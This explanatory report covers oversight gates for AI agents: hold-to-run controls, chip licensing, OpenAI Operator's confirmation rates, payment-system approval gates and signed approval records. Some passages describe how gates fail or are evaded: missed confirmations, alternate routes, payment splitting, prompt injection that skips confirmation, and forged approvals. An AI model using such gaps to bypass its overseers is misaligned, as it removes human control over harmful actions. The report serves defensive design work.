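# Requiring proven human oversight before an AI system may act: what it would take and why it is hard to demonstrate

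## What an oversight gate is and what "proven presence" would have to prove

An oversight gate is a mechanism that keeps an AI system from starting, continuing to run or carrying out an action unless a human supervisor is present or has approved. Software companies build such gates into AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks such as sending email, editing files or moving money. Engineers have long built similar gates into trains, machine tools and weapons. The purpose is to stop a machine from doing harm while unsupervised. Building a gate is fairly easy, but showing an outsider that it works is much harder, mostly because "a human was there" can mean many different things.

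Suppose an AI agent in a company's accounts department prepares a payment of €48,000 to a supplier whose bank details changed last week. Company rules require a person to approve any payment above €10,000. The payment goes out, the new account turns out to belong to a fraudster, and the log entry is marked "approved by a human".

Those words could describe several different events. The finance manager may have opened the invoice and phoned the supplier, or she may have tapped a notification in a taxi. A colleague may have used her password. Or she may have approved a whole class of supplier payments in the spring, and software applied that approval to this one without anyone acting that day. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), a proposed design for agent add-ons, allows something similar. Software approves some irreversible actions without prompting anyone, because the operator's policy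 allows it, and the system still records the request, the decision and the execution. There is nothing improper in this, but a decision record alone doesn't show that a person decided. Gervais, in *What proof of human presence must mean*, an article for the trade site Biometric Update, wants records to distinguish a fresh human confirmation from an action that went ahead under an earlier delegation.

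### Three things that "activation" can mean

A vendor who promises that an agent "cannot be activated without a human" might mean any of three events by "activated". One is switching the system on, as when a supervisor logs in at nine and the agent starts work. The gate does nothing after that, so the supervisor could go home at ten past nine and the agent would keep running until evening.

A gate can also control whether the system keeps running. It stays open only while the supervisor keeps giving some signal, such as pressure on a pedal or an answer to a regular prompt. Engineers call this hold-to-run. When the signal ends, the system enters its safe state, the fallback condition its designers chose.

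The last kind of gate controls whether a single action takes effect. The agent works freely, but the gated action, in this case the payment, waits until somebody approves it. In the accounts department, only this kind of gate would have required a person to approve the €48,000 payment itself. With a start-up gate, the manager would have given approval hours before the payment existed.

All three can rest on presence, meaning that an authorised, living person is at the controls at the relevant time. Presence in this sense does not imply attention or understanding.

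The idea draws on two older safeguards. With a dead-man's control, a train driver keeps a handle or pedal pressed, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. This works well if the driver collapses, but poorly if the driver is daydreaming with a foot still on the pedal. The two-person rule, best known from nuclear weapons, prevents anyone from carrying out a dangerous act alone. Schrock's *EP Authorization Receipts* (June 2026), a proposal for AI agents, includes a similar rule that whoever initiates an action must not approve it.

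### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on human control usually distinguish a human "in the loop" from a human "on the loop", often without saying exactly how they differ. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish them by their causal role, comparing the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them.

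Baum and Laux's best illustration comes from a well-known scale of automation that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. At level 5 the computer acts if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. Baum and Laux think this changes the kind of role the human has, although on the scale it is one more step towards autonomy. If the finance manager falls asleep, the payment waits for her under the approval rule but is sent when the time runs out under the veto rule.

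Hold-to-run is hard to classify in this scheme. The machine produces no output unless someone presses the pedal, so by the definition that person is in the loop. Yet their main job is to watch the machine and stop it when something goes wrong, which is work on the loop. The taxonomy allows this, since one person can hold several roles in different parts of a system. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes but picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it.

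Baum and Laux argue that human oversight, in the legal and ethical sense, is a role *on* the loop. An overseer is someone whom the organisation has prepared, and who is in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. A person who has to click "approve" on every decision, and does so without judgment, is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. Anyone whose approval the process needs is also part of that process, with a queue to clear, and may lose the critical distance that oversight requires. Where one person must do both jobs, Baum and Laux recommend adding an independent overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions.

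The argument is conceptual, and the paper contains no experiment. One could also reject its terminology, since a second accountant who must countersign an invoice, and who checks it independently first, seems to be both in the loop and overseeing. The practical warning still holds whichever terms are used. A gate can guarantee that somebody provides input, but showing that the input is any good requires separate evidence.

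### What oversight is supposed to achieve

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar and has twenty authors from computer science, psychology, law and other fields. Baum and Laux are among them, so the two papers are not independent.

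"Deliberate" excludes someone who merely happens to be in the room, because an organisation has to assign the role and train people for it. Effectiveness is even harder to prove, because showing that harm went down requires comparing outcomes with and without the supervisor, or at least testing whether the supervisor catches mistakes. A count of approvals or a perfect attendance record does not show this, so proving that a supervisor was present establishes at most a precondition for effective oversight.

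The framework distinguishes three grades of success. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person spots a bad output and overrides it, which is what the payment gate is for. In synergy, the most ambitious grade, person and machine together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to let good outputs through as well as stop bad ones.

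Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to four settings, including hiring. In the hiring case, writing down who was responsible for what revealed a risk that responsibility would become diffused between two formally designated overseers. Adding a second approver to fix a weak gate could create the same risk.

### The chain of claims

Between a button press and a reduction in harm lie at least five claims about the supervisor. Each can be true while the next one is false, as the finance manager can show:

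1. An authorised person is there. (She is at her desk, logged in with her own key, and deep in a phone call about something else.)
2. She is attending. (She reads the requests as they come, and they come at six a minute.)
3. She has time. (She gets an hour for each payment, but her screen shows only the agent's summary, which omits the change of bank details.)
4. She can judge the case. (She sees the change and knows what it may mean, but "reject" only returns the payment to the queue, and her boss has told her to stop holding up suppliers.)
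5. She is free and able to stop it. (She could have stopped it, and this time a forged letter took her in.)

The last example is included because even the full chain gives only a fair chance of catching the error. The order of the links isn't strictly logical either, since a person can have the authority to stop a payment that she never looks at. But a break in any link makes the approval worthless as a safeguard.

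Others divide the problem similarly. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly, and whether they have the authority, skill, willingness and a practical way to intervene at that moment. They warn that poor designs create an "illusion of human control", in which people carry the responsibility without the power to prevent harm. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) quotes the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which said in September 2026 that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough". The committee was writing about automated decisions on people, and wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach their own view. Crick, a scientific adviser to the British government writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in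 the time they have.

The independence the committee asks for is easy to lose. Baum and Laux propose testing for it by asking whether the person could have reached the same judgment by other means. A manager could if she had the invoice and the supplier's old phone number, but not if she had only the agent's summary, however long she studied it. The loss can also be gradual. Their example is a clinician who has worked with an intensive-care warning system for so long that she perceives danger in the system's terms, even when she overrules it.

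### Asserted presence and proven presence

Proven presence means evidence of human oversight that someone who distrusts the operator can check, such as an approval signed with a key only the supervisor holds. A policy that requires a supervisor, a job title with "oversight" in it and a log that the company's own administrators can edit are easy to produce, but they are only assertions, because an outsider has to take the company's word for them. Checkable evidence is rare in current agent software. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten agent runtimes and, based on a reading of their interfaces, found none that produces an approval record a third party can verify.

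Evidence that convinces one party may also be useless to another. The finance manager's boss may be content with the door-badge records. An auditor will want records that the accounts department cannot rewrite. The supplier's bank has no access to the company's systems, so it needs something it can verify from outside.

A claim of human presence also has a level of confidence, which depends on how hard the evidence is to fake and on what the claim assumes. A usable claim about the €48,000 payment might be that the key enrolled to this manager signed this amount and this account number less than a minute before the payment left. The bank can check the signature, and the claim fails if somebody else had her phone and its PIN. This claim is much narrower than "approved by a human", and a sceptic can test it.

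Even so, it establishes little more than the first claim in the chain. Gervais, who founded the technology company ApexTransform and broadly favours biometric approval, concedes that no process of this kind can prove understanding, freedom from coercion or the wisdom of a decision. That seems right for a single approval. Over many approvals, an organisation can do somewhat better by planting known mistakes and counting how many the supervisor catches, but the resulting catch rate doesn't show what happened with any one payment.

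### What exists so far

The review *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most production systems have points at which a human operator can inspect, approve or reject proposed actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) places sending money in the strictest of three tiers, where the agent must wait for explicit approval. But a gate may have been off when the agent acted. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code has five permission levels, ranging from a prompt before every dangerous action to no gates. An outsider would need to know which level applied at the time.

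Existing law covers parts of the idea in general terms. The EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, and its data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Schwemer and Koivisto, Verfassungsblog, 2025) finds it unclear whether human intervention under data protection law brings accountability or is largely symbolic. In finance, a Monetary Authority of Singapore framework covers how firms can authorise agents' actions, record them and escalate them to a person, as Wei You Pan of the software company MongoDB describes in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times).

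Detailed standards are still drafts. The closest is prEN 18229-3, a European draft on human oversight that is part of the *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body. DIN accepted comments on it until 7 October 2026. The draft's headings include reaction time, tests for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence) and the transition to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, it has a section on "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", which comes close to a gate. No heading concerns evidence that the supervisor was present.

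European standards work now covers logging separately from human oversight. In December 2025, guidance from the Spanish AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), referred to a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, that part of the series, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), dealt only with logging. Anyone who wants to prove presence will need both the logging and the human oversight provisions. A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), was open for comment until February 2026.

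The August version of Schrock's draft, *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (2026), goes further towards proof than any other proposal. It specifies a receipt that ties an enrolled approver's key to one exact action before the agent carries it out. The draft is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, and has no formal standing there. It covers approval but not the approver's attention, time or judgment. As of early October 2026, no standards body appears to have adopted a standard for the whole chain, from an authorised person at the controls to that person's freedom to stop the machine.

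## Choosing what the gate blocks and what happens when the supervisor leaves

Requiring a supervisor to be present protects people only if her absence stops something, so a designer has to decide early what the gate will block. The accounts agent that sent the €48,000 payment could be gated in four ways. The chip that runs the agent could stop computing when its licence expires. The agent's session could halt whenever the finance manager leaves. The company could let the agent read invoices unattended but require her to be there while it uses the banking site. Or the agent could work alone and need her only for the payment.

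| Where the gate sits | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chip | All work on that chip once the licence runs out | Harm under a valid licence, and all work on chips without the mechanism | New firmware or hardware, a licensing authority, idle machines when a renewal is late |
| The running session | Everything the agent does while nobody is there | Harm that happens while the supervisor is there but looking elsewhere | A person's time for the whole job |
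| A class of sensitive tasks | Unattended work on, say, email or banking sites | Harm that starts somewhere nobody thought sensitive | Part of a person's time, and the work of keeping the list current |
| The single action | One payment, email or deletion | Actions that trigger no request, and damage that builds up from harmless-looking steps | An interruption for every gated action |

A wider gate gives the supervisor less to base a judgment on. A chip licence covers every program on the chip, honest or fraudulent, whereas a request to approve one payment can show the manager the amount and the new account number. An accounts department should therefore probably build the action gate first. However, that gate interrupts the manager most often, which creates a workload problem.

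### Licensing the chip

Proposals for chip gates come from a debate about national security. Their supporters want governments to be able to halt the training of dangerous AI models and to make smuggled chips useless. The best-known idea is offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid digital licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that manufacturers could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, its built-in control software:

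1. A regulator issues a licence, a small file that names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a number of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a processor's work). The regulator signs the file with its private key.
2. When the chip starts up, the firmware looks for a licence in memory. It checks the signature, the name of the chip, and whether the serial number is higher than that of any licence the chip has used before.
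3. If everything matches, the firmware records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and the chip runs normally. Without a valid licence it does no computing at all.
4. A meter counts down the cycles. At zero the chip halts and the firmware looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence grants a million billion cycles, which would last nearly eight days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second. A regulator who stopped issuing licences might have to wait a week for the chips to stop, and longer if their owner had saved up spare licences. Petrie suggests that regulators prevent hoarding by asking for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. He has no complete answer to physical tampering with the meter, though he thinks attackers would struggle to repeat it reliably on thousands of chips.

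Such a licence is weak evidence that a human is present. Petrie expects that software could handle most of the reporting and licence entry, and in one variant the regulator's key immediately signs any request from a pre-authorised chip. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let chips renew "digitally or through human-mediated workflows", and only the human-mediated route requires a person. Even that person would authorise a block of computing time without seeing the payments or emails that result from it.

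Designs also differ on what happens at expiry. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) allows for either a shutdown or reduced capacity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip drops to 1% of its performance. That slowdown would ruin a training run that needs months at full speed, but an agent that normally needs ten seconds of computing to send a payment would still send it in about 17 minutes.

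According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), offline licensing did not exist on current hardware as of May 2026, and many chips already in use lack the firmware a retrofit would need. Petrie, who had been more hopeful, read Nvidia's public documentation as implying that its H100 chip had the necessary security features, and thought a firmware version could reach existing chips within a year. Two years later, Ansari still describes hardware off-switches as plausible but without a working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the mechanism, and four more years before enough chips carry it. He thinks the politics of remote disablement are a bigger obstacle than the engineering, because many states would refuse to let a foreign authority switch off their computers.

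Congress is moving toward a more modest measure. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in 2025 that he planned a bill to track exported chips and prevent unlicensed ones from starting up. The Chip Security Act, which he co-sponsors, covers only the tracking. It would let the authorities find a diverted chip but not disable it, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not yet passed it. Foster intends to return to licensing in 2027 with a bill requiring chips to verify their licences before they could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite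 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

*5G CATS* (2026) proposes hardware that would itself enforce a location limit, whereas most tracking schemes produce a report and leave the response to an exporter or regulator. None of this is a practical option, though, for a company that wants a person to oversee its agent's payments in the next few years.

### One key turn, a steady grip, or a request each time

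Wherever the gate sits, it can require a key turned once at the start, a control held down throughout the job (hold-to-run), or approval for each action. Turning a key takes seconds and is enough for a machine that can do little harm once it is running. Hold-to-run occupies the supervisor for the whole job, but the machine stops within moments of her leaving. With approval for each action, she is free between requests and decides on a specific action each time.

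Industrial robots have the most refined version of hold-to-run. A technician who programs a robot arm often has to stand within its reach, carrying a handheld controller called a teaching pendant. The pendant has an enabling switch with three positions, which IDEC's *Enabling Switches*, a manufacturer's product page, describes as off, on and off:

1. With the switch released, the robot cannot move.
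2. With the switch pressed lightly and held in the middle, the robot can move.
3. With the switch squeezed hard, the robot stops.

IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* explains that startled people either let go of what they are holding or grip it tighter. The switch therefore stops the machine both when it is released and when it is squeezed to its last position. With an ordinary two-position handle, a panicked grip would keep the robot moving.

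According to the International Electrotechnical Commission's summary (IEC, 2020) of IEC 60947-5-8, the standard for these switches, holding the switch only allows a separate control to start the machine, and letting go both stops the machine and prevents a new start. When an operator relaxes a hard squeeze after a fright, the switch moves back through the middle position, which would briefly restore permission to move. *HE5B ø16mm Round Three-position Enabling Switches*, the manual for one IDEC model, specifies that the switch stays off on the way back. Designers of AI agents could copy this, because a supervisor's return to her desk does not mean she has decided that the agent should carry on.

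Surgical robots use a different signal. At the console of a da Vinci robot, the surgeon looks into a viewer while the instruments inside the patient copy her hand movements. According to dVRK's *Introduction*, part of the documentation for a research kit that reuses da Vinci hardware, a sensor detects whether her head is in the viewer, and by default the system does not allow this remote control unless it is. So when her head leaves the viewer, her hands should no longer drive the instruments.

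dVRK's *da Vinci Head Sensor* describes four flashing lights on one side of the opening and four light detectors on the other. The sensor only detects a head, so a surgeon with her eyes shut would presumably pass. Its great advantage is that she shows she is present without extra effort, because she has to put her head there anyway to see. Researchers without the sensor have used a foot pedal instead, which dVRK calls reasonable for brief experiments but not very convenient. Like pressing the pedal, having to click "still here" every five minutes would be an extra chore for an office worker, and people look for ways to get rid of chores.

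### Operator: a presence gate and an action gate in one product

OpenAI applied both ideas to ordinary web browsing in Operator, an AI agent it released as a research preview in January 2025 and has since withdrawn. Operator looked at screenshots of a browser and clicked and typed as a person would, for example to order groceries. The *Operator System Card* (2025) explains how OpenAI tried to limit the damage from the agent's mistakes.

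The model was supposed to refuse some tasks altogether, such as banking transactions. It was supposed to ask the user for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. On certain websites, including email services, a "watch mode" required supervision and paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. The warning then offered a choice between "Keep paused" and "Monitor task", so here too the user had to act deliberately to resume the task.

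Watch mode was a hold-to-run control for a class of sensitive tasks. It would have stopped the agent when the user walked away. But a user who stayed on the page and scrolled occasionally while talking on the phone might well have kept it running, just as an inattentive train driver can keep a train running by resting a foot on the pedal. Carmakers have gone further by monitoring the driver's eyes.

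OpenAI first measured how often the model went wrong without safeguards. It ran 100 tasks resembling those it expected from users, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

- The agent sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases it removed email labels in bulk by mistake.
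- It set a reminder to take medication for the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item in a food delivery.

With only 100 tasks, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. The errors are mundane, and some are easier than others for a user to catch when asked to confirm an action. She can see at a glance that an email is about to go to the wrong person, but to catch the medication error she would have to remember the right date herself.

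OpenAI then tested the confirmations on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, the model asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where the company's policy required it. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from model mistakes by about 90%. It didn't explain how it reached this estimate, which may be based on the 92% figure. If OpenAI counted every mistake that came with a request as prevented, the estimate is right only if users read each request and notice what is wrong with it. A 90% reduction would lower the rate of serious errors from five per 100 tasks to about one per 200. Someone who gave the agent ten tasks a day would still see a serious error roughly every 20 working days.

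The bigger difficulty is that the model itself controlled when confirmation requests appeared. In about 8% of cases that needed a confirmation, no request appeared, so even a perfectly diligent user had nothing to reject and no sign that a request was missing. If the misses were independent, a user whose tasks called for 20 confirmations would have only about a 19% chance of seeing all 20 requests. They probably weren't independent, because a model that fails to flag one kind of risky action will tend to miss it again. Some users would therefore have seen every request, while for others the same kind of request would have repeatedly failed to appear.

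Results were better than the average where the stakes were highest. After OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025, OpenAI (2025) measured 94% overall and 100% for the financial transactions in its test set. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports 91% overall for the successor product, which it calls an underestimate because of flaws in the test. The product scored 100% on financial transactions and 99.9% on high-stakes messages. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a perfect score on a finite set doesn't rule out a miss in use. Still, the results suggest that the agent would probably be more likely to delete a calendar entry without asking than to make a payment without asking.

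### What current agents do instead

OpenAI kept watch mode in ChatGPT agent, the successor to Operator, and then withdrew that product too. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* announces the withdrawal and directs users to ChatGPT Work, where the agent uses a browser on a remote computer. There, OpenAI no longer generally requires the user to be present. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, a task can continue after the user closes her computer or turns off her phone, and it pauses when the agent needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. OpenAI says the agent will ask before it makes a payment, confirms a booking or does anything else that could be hard to reverse.

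People delegate work so that they don't have to watch it, and watch mode removed much of that benefit by stopping the agent whenever they looked away. It also offered little protection when the user was present but not watching. Without it, however, the agent acts unsupervised between confirmations, so any confirmation that fails to appear matters more.

The cloud browser has a second gate, which controls the websites the agent may visit. By default, the user approves each new site. She can instead choose "Auto approve", under which ChatGPT reviews the address and asks her only if it seems unsafe, or "Always allow", which OpenAI advises against. Permission to visit a site does not count as approval for a payment made there. This is sensible, because a person who lets the agent into her bank's website to read a statement has not agreed to a transfer.

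OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its guide to permissions, separates what an agent working on the user's own computer can reach from what it must ask about. A sandbox, a restricted area around the agent, determines which files and network resources it can reach. In the standard mode, the agent edits files in its workspace freely and needs the user's approval to go beyond it. In "Auto-review" mode, software reviews those requests instead of the user. In "Full access" mode, the agent can edit any file and use the network without approval. An outsider told that a request "went through review" would need to know whether a person or a program reviewed it.

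The French developer Mistral uses the type of operation to decide what needs approval. Its agent, Work, stops for approval before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system, according to Mistral's *Safety and approvals*. A rule like this is easier to check than a model's judgment of risk, because an auditor can list the operations and try each one. The rule also produces more requests, including many trivial ones.

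Most products let users or administrators loosen such rules. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, its agents for businesses need human approval by default for actions that change data, but whoever sets up the agent can change this. For connected apps, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists choices that range from approving one action to "Always allow", which lets future actions proceed without further prompts. "Always allow" is available on some personal accounts, but not to members of managed workspaces.

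### Stopping without making things worse

When the gate closes, the system has to enter a safe state, and pausing is only sometimes the right one. Pausing suited Operator because an unsent email can wait. But a car that stopped driving at motorway speed when its supervisor looked away would create a new danger. It has to slow down and find somewhere to stop, so it must keep acting for a while without the supervisor it is meant to require. The gate can block a new journey or a lane change, but it has to allow steering.

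Surgery raises a similar problem. An instrument that stops following the surgeon's hands may still be inside the patient. Under a draft manual from Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot, staff who cannot remove an instrument before restarting the system after a fault must watch its arm closely to make sure it doesn't move. So the machine's safe state depends on other people in the room. Interrupting a task can also mean repeating it. *Surgeon Console*, an anonymous online guide and so a weak source, warns that if the surgeon lifts her head while a stapler is clamping, the clamping stops and she has to do it again.

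Software can have the same problem as the half-closed stapler. Suppose the accounts agent is moving 4,000 supplier records to a new format, and the manager leaves after 2,000. If the agent freezes there, half of the records are in a format that the payment software may not be able to read. Databases can prevent this with a transaction, a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. The gate should then come before the transaction, so that the change starts only if the manager is there and goes through in full even if she leaves a second later. For longer jobs, the designer can break the work into batches, each of which leaves the records usable, and close the gate only between batches. The agent may then keep working for a while after the supervisor leaves, and whoever specifies the gate should state how long that can last.

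Circumstances can also change during a pause. An hour later, the agent's login may have expired, or a colleague may have paid the invoice. According to OpenAI's page on ChatGPT agent, after a user had taken over the browser and handed it back, the agent sometimes had to re-establish its run or prompt the user again. It is safer for the agent to recheck the situation after any pause, because the earlier approval may no longer make sense.

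If the supervisor never answers, a gated action should stay blocked, but agents do not treat every question as a gate. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent profile of the product, recorded that the agent could in some cases proceed if the user gave no feedback. That is harmless when the agent is asking which of two restaurants she prefers, but it is a serious flaw if the question was the only thing stopping the agent from making a booking. Someone also needs to be told when an action is waiting, or the supplier goes unpaid and the staff soon ask for a way round the gate.

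### Covering every route, and who should do the checking

A gate on one route is of little use if the agent can reach the same result by another. ChatGPT agent is a small example. According to the same help page, it could not read data from synchronised apps such as Google Drive in business accounts, but if the company had enabled Google Drive for chat and deep research, the agent could still get the data that way. An administrator who had checked only the first route would have thought the agent had no access to the data.

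The cloud browser raises the same issue, because ChatGPT may use a connected app instead when the app can complete the task directly. If a company put its payment gate in the browser, the gate would not block a payment made through the accounting app. Chip licensing has a similar gap, since developers could add older, unregistered chips to a training run.

The way to cover every route is to put the check at the place where they all meet, which is the system that carries out the action. For the €48,000 payment, that is the company's payment system:

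1. The agent submits the payment but has no credentials that would let it release the money.
2. The payment system holds the payment and shows the manager the amount and the account number from its own data, without relying on the agent's summary.
3. She approves or rejects it.
4. Before releasing the money, the payment system compares the payment with what she approved. If the agent has changed the account number in the meantime, the payment fails.

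Under this arrangement, if the agent fails to ask for approval, the payment stays in the queue, whereas with Operator's confirmations the action went ahead. A signed record of the approval could extend the same check to the supplier's bank.

Security is another reason to keep the check out of the model. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, hoping the agent will follow them. In OpenAI's May 2025 tests, the newer Operator model was susceptible to 20% of such attacks when tested without the separate monitor that served as the main defence. An attacker who can get a model to send money can presumably also get it to skip the confirmation, so the gate would fail when the company most needs it. A payment system that takes its rules from the company and never reads the web page or email cannot be manipulated this way.

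If the check moves to the payment system, it has to follow a fixed rule, and fixed rules leave gaps. If approval starts at €10,000, an agent that splits the €48,000 into five payments of €9,600 needs no approval. The company can close that gap by applying the threshold to the total paid to the same account over a week, or by requiring approval for the first payment to any new bank details, whatever the amount. Someone will find another gap, so the model's own judgment is still useful. It may flag an invoice that breaks no rule but looks wrong. The company can let the agent ask for approval more often than the rules require, as long as it can't ask less often.

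## Proving who is there and what they approved

A payment system that waits for the finance manager's approval needs a way to recognise it, and the supplier's bank may want to check it later. The usual solution for both is a digital signature, which a device computes using a private key (a long secret number). Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone who controls the private key can make one. If the manager's private key never leaves her phone, neither the agent nor the company's administrators can sign in her place.

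A valid signature proves very little about the key's owner. Someone may have stolen the phone that holds the key, a program may have triggered the key while the owner slept, or a fraudster may be reusing an old approval. Designers add safeguards to rule out these possibilities one at a time.

| Part | What it adds | False claim it rules out | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private key | A signature that nobody can make without the key | "She approved it", when an administrator wrote the log entry | Somebody else is using her key |
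| Touch (user presence) | A physical gesture at the device | "Somebody was there", when a program triggered the key | A stranger touched the device |
| Biometric or PIN (user verification) | A check that this is the device's enrolled user | "It was her", when a thief had her phone | A colleague knows her PIN |
| Liveness check | A test that the face or finger belongs to a living person there now | "It was her face", when someone held up a photograph | She is there but not reading |
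| One-time random number | A link between the signature and one request | "She approved this payment too", when someone copied an old approval | Someone holds back a genuine approval and uses it later |
| Expiry time | A limit on how long the approval counts | "Her approval is current", when she gave it in the spring | The situation changes before the time runs out |
| Tamper-evident log | A record that nobody can quietly alter | "There was no such approval", after someone deleted it | The log's operator shows different people different logs |

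### Touches, PINs and faces

Web Authentication, or WebAuthn, is the standard behind passkeys, which let people sign in to websites with a fingerprint or PIN instead of a password. A website sends the user's device a challenge, a random number it has not used before. The device returns a signed answer with flags that show what the user did. An approval system can use the same exchange. The third version of the standard became final on 25 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *WebAuthn Level 3 lets one passkey cover at least five related domains*. Schrock's draft on authorization receipts cites the second version, from 2021, but this should cause little trouble because the blog *self-issued* describes the new version as compatible with the old ones.

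One flag indicates user presence, which usually means that somebody touched the device. Waite (2024), in a discussion among people working on the standard, pointed out that every authentication includes this test. A separate flag indicates user verification, for which the device asks for a biometric, a PIN or a similar proof. The two are easy to confuse. Cappalli (2025), one of the standard's editors, corrected someone who had assumed that any authentication with an on-screen prompt verifies the user. The prompt may ask only for a touch, which a colleague could provide.

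Whoever builds the gate must also make verification mandatory. Corbado's *WebAuthn user verification and user presence* explains that a website can mark it as "preferred" or "required". The exchange can succeed without verification if it is only "preferred". With "required", the website must reject any answer in which the verification flag is missing. An auditor should check this setting, which takes a few minutes, because the approval screen may look the same to the manager either way.

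The fingerprint stays on the device, and the website receives only the flag. This protects the manager's privacy, but the company cannot tell from the flag whether the person used a fingerprint or a PIN, or whether the device tested for a living person. If the company wants a liveness check, it needs separate evidence that one took place and some reason to trust the product that ran it.

Authenticators also fail in mundane ways. People share PINs, sensors sometimes accept a fake, and an impostor may persuade a help desk to issue a replacement. Enrolment is another weak point. In an example from W3C, the consortium that publishes the standard, a user signs in to an existing account, possibly with a password, and then registers her phone. A thief who has the password can register his own phone and then use his fingerprint to authenticate as her.

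### Old approvals and altered records

The random number did not exist until somebody issued the request, so it shows that the manager signed after that. It doesn't show how long after, and it doesn't stop anyone from keeping the signed approval for later use. The expiry time limits how long the approval can be kept and still used. But with only an expiry time, a fraudster could use one approval for two identical payments within the same 15 minutes. Schrock therefore does not accept a timestamp alone as evidence of freshness, and requires random numbers of at least 128 bits, which are far too long to guess.

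A tamper-evident log reveals changes made after the event. Software computes a hash of each entry, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single digit. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and hashes those results in pairs, until one fingerprint covers the whole log. The log's operator signs that final fingerprint at intervals. Anyone who kept the signed fingerprint from June can check in October whether the entries it covers have changed. This structure, called a Merkle tree, also takes little computation to prove that an entry belongs to the log. In Schrock's sample log of 90,210 entries, the proof needs at most 17 fingerprints.

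The log matters most when someone steals a key. A thief who gets the manager's key in October can sign an approval and date it June, and the signature will be valid. Without an independent record of what existed in June, nobody can tell the forgery from a real June approval, so Schrock tells verifiers to return "indeterminate" when the order of events matters. The operator could also run two logs and show one to the auditor and the other to the bank. To address this, Schrock recommends that independent operators compare and countersign logs. Several servers under one company's control do not count as independent.

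Companies sometimes save effort by protecting a log with a secret that its writer and its checker share. Anyone who can check such a log can also forge it, so it convinces nobody else. Schrock bans shared secrets from every step that an outsider has to verify.

### A wire transfer with two signatures

The August version of Schrock's draft combines most of these parts in an example where an agent tries to wire $2.4 million. Under the company's policy for wires above $100,000, two people have to approve it. The times come from the draft's sample records.

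1. At 17:21:04 the agent submits its request, which lists the amount, the currency, the recipient's account, the policy and the agent's own identifier. Software puts these fields in a fixed order and hashes them. The result is the action hash.
2. A second later, the approval software prepares a separate document for each approver. It contains the action hash, a hash of the policy, the approver's identifier, the address of the payment system and fresh random numbers. It expires at 17:36:05, after 15 minutes.
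3. At 17:24:40 a fictional controller named Jordan Chen, having seen the request, passes a biometric or PIN check, and Chen's device signs a hash of Chen's document. The other approver does the same with the other document. Their signatures cover different documents that contain the same action hash.
4. The payment system acts as the executor, the system that will carry out the action. It recomputes the hashes, and checks the signatures, the verification flags, the 15-minute limit and whether these are the approvers that its current policy names.
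5. At 17:25:02 the approval counts as used. If anyone presents it to the payment system again, the system rejects it.

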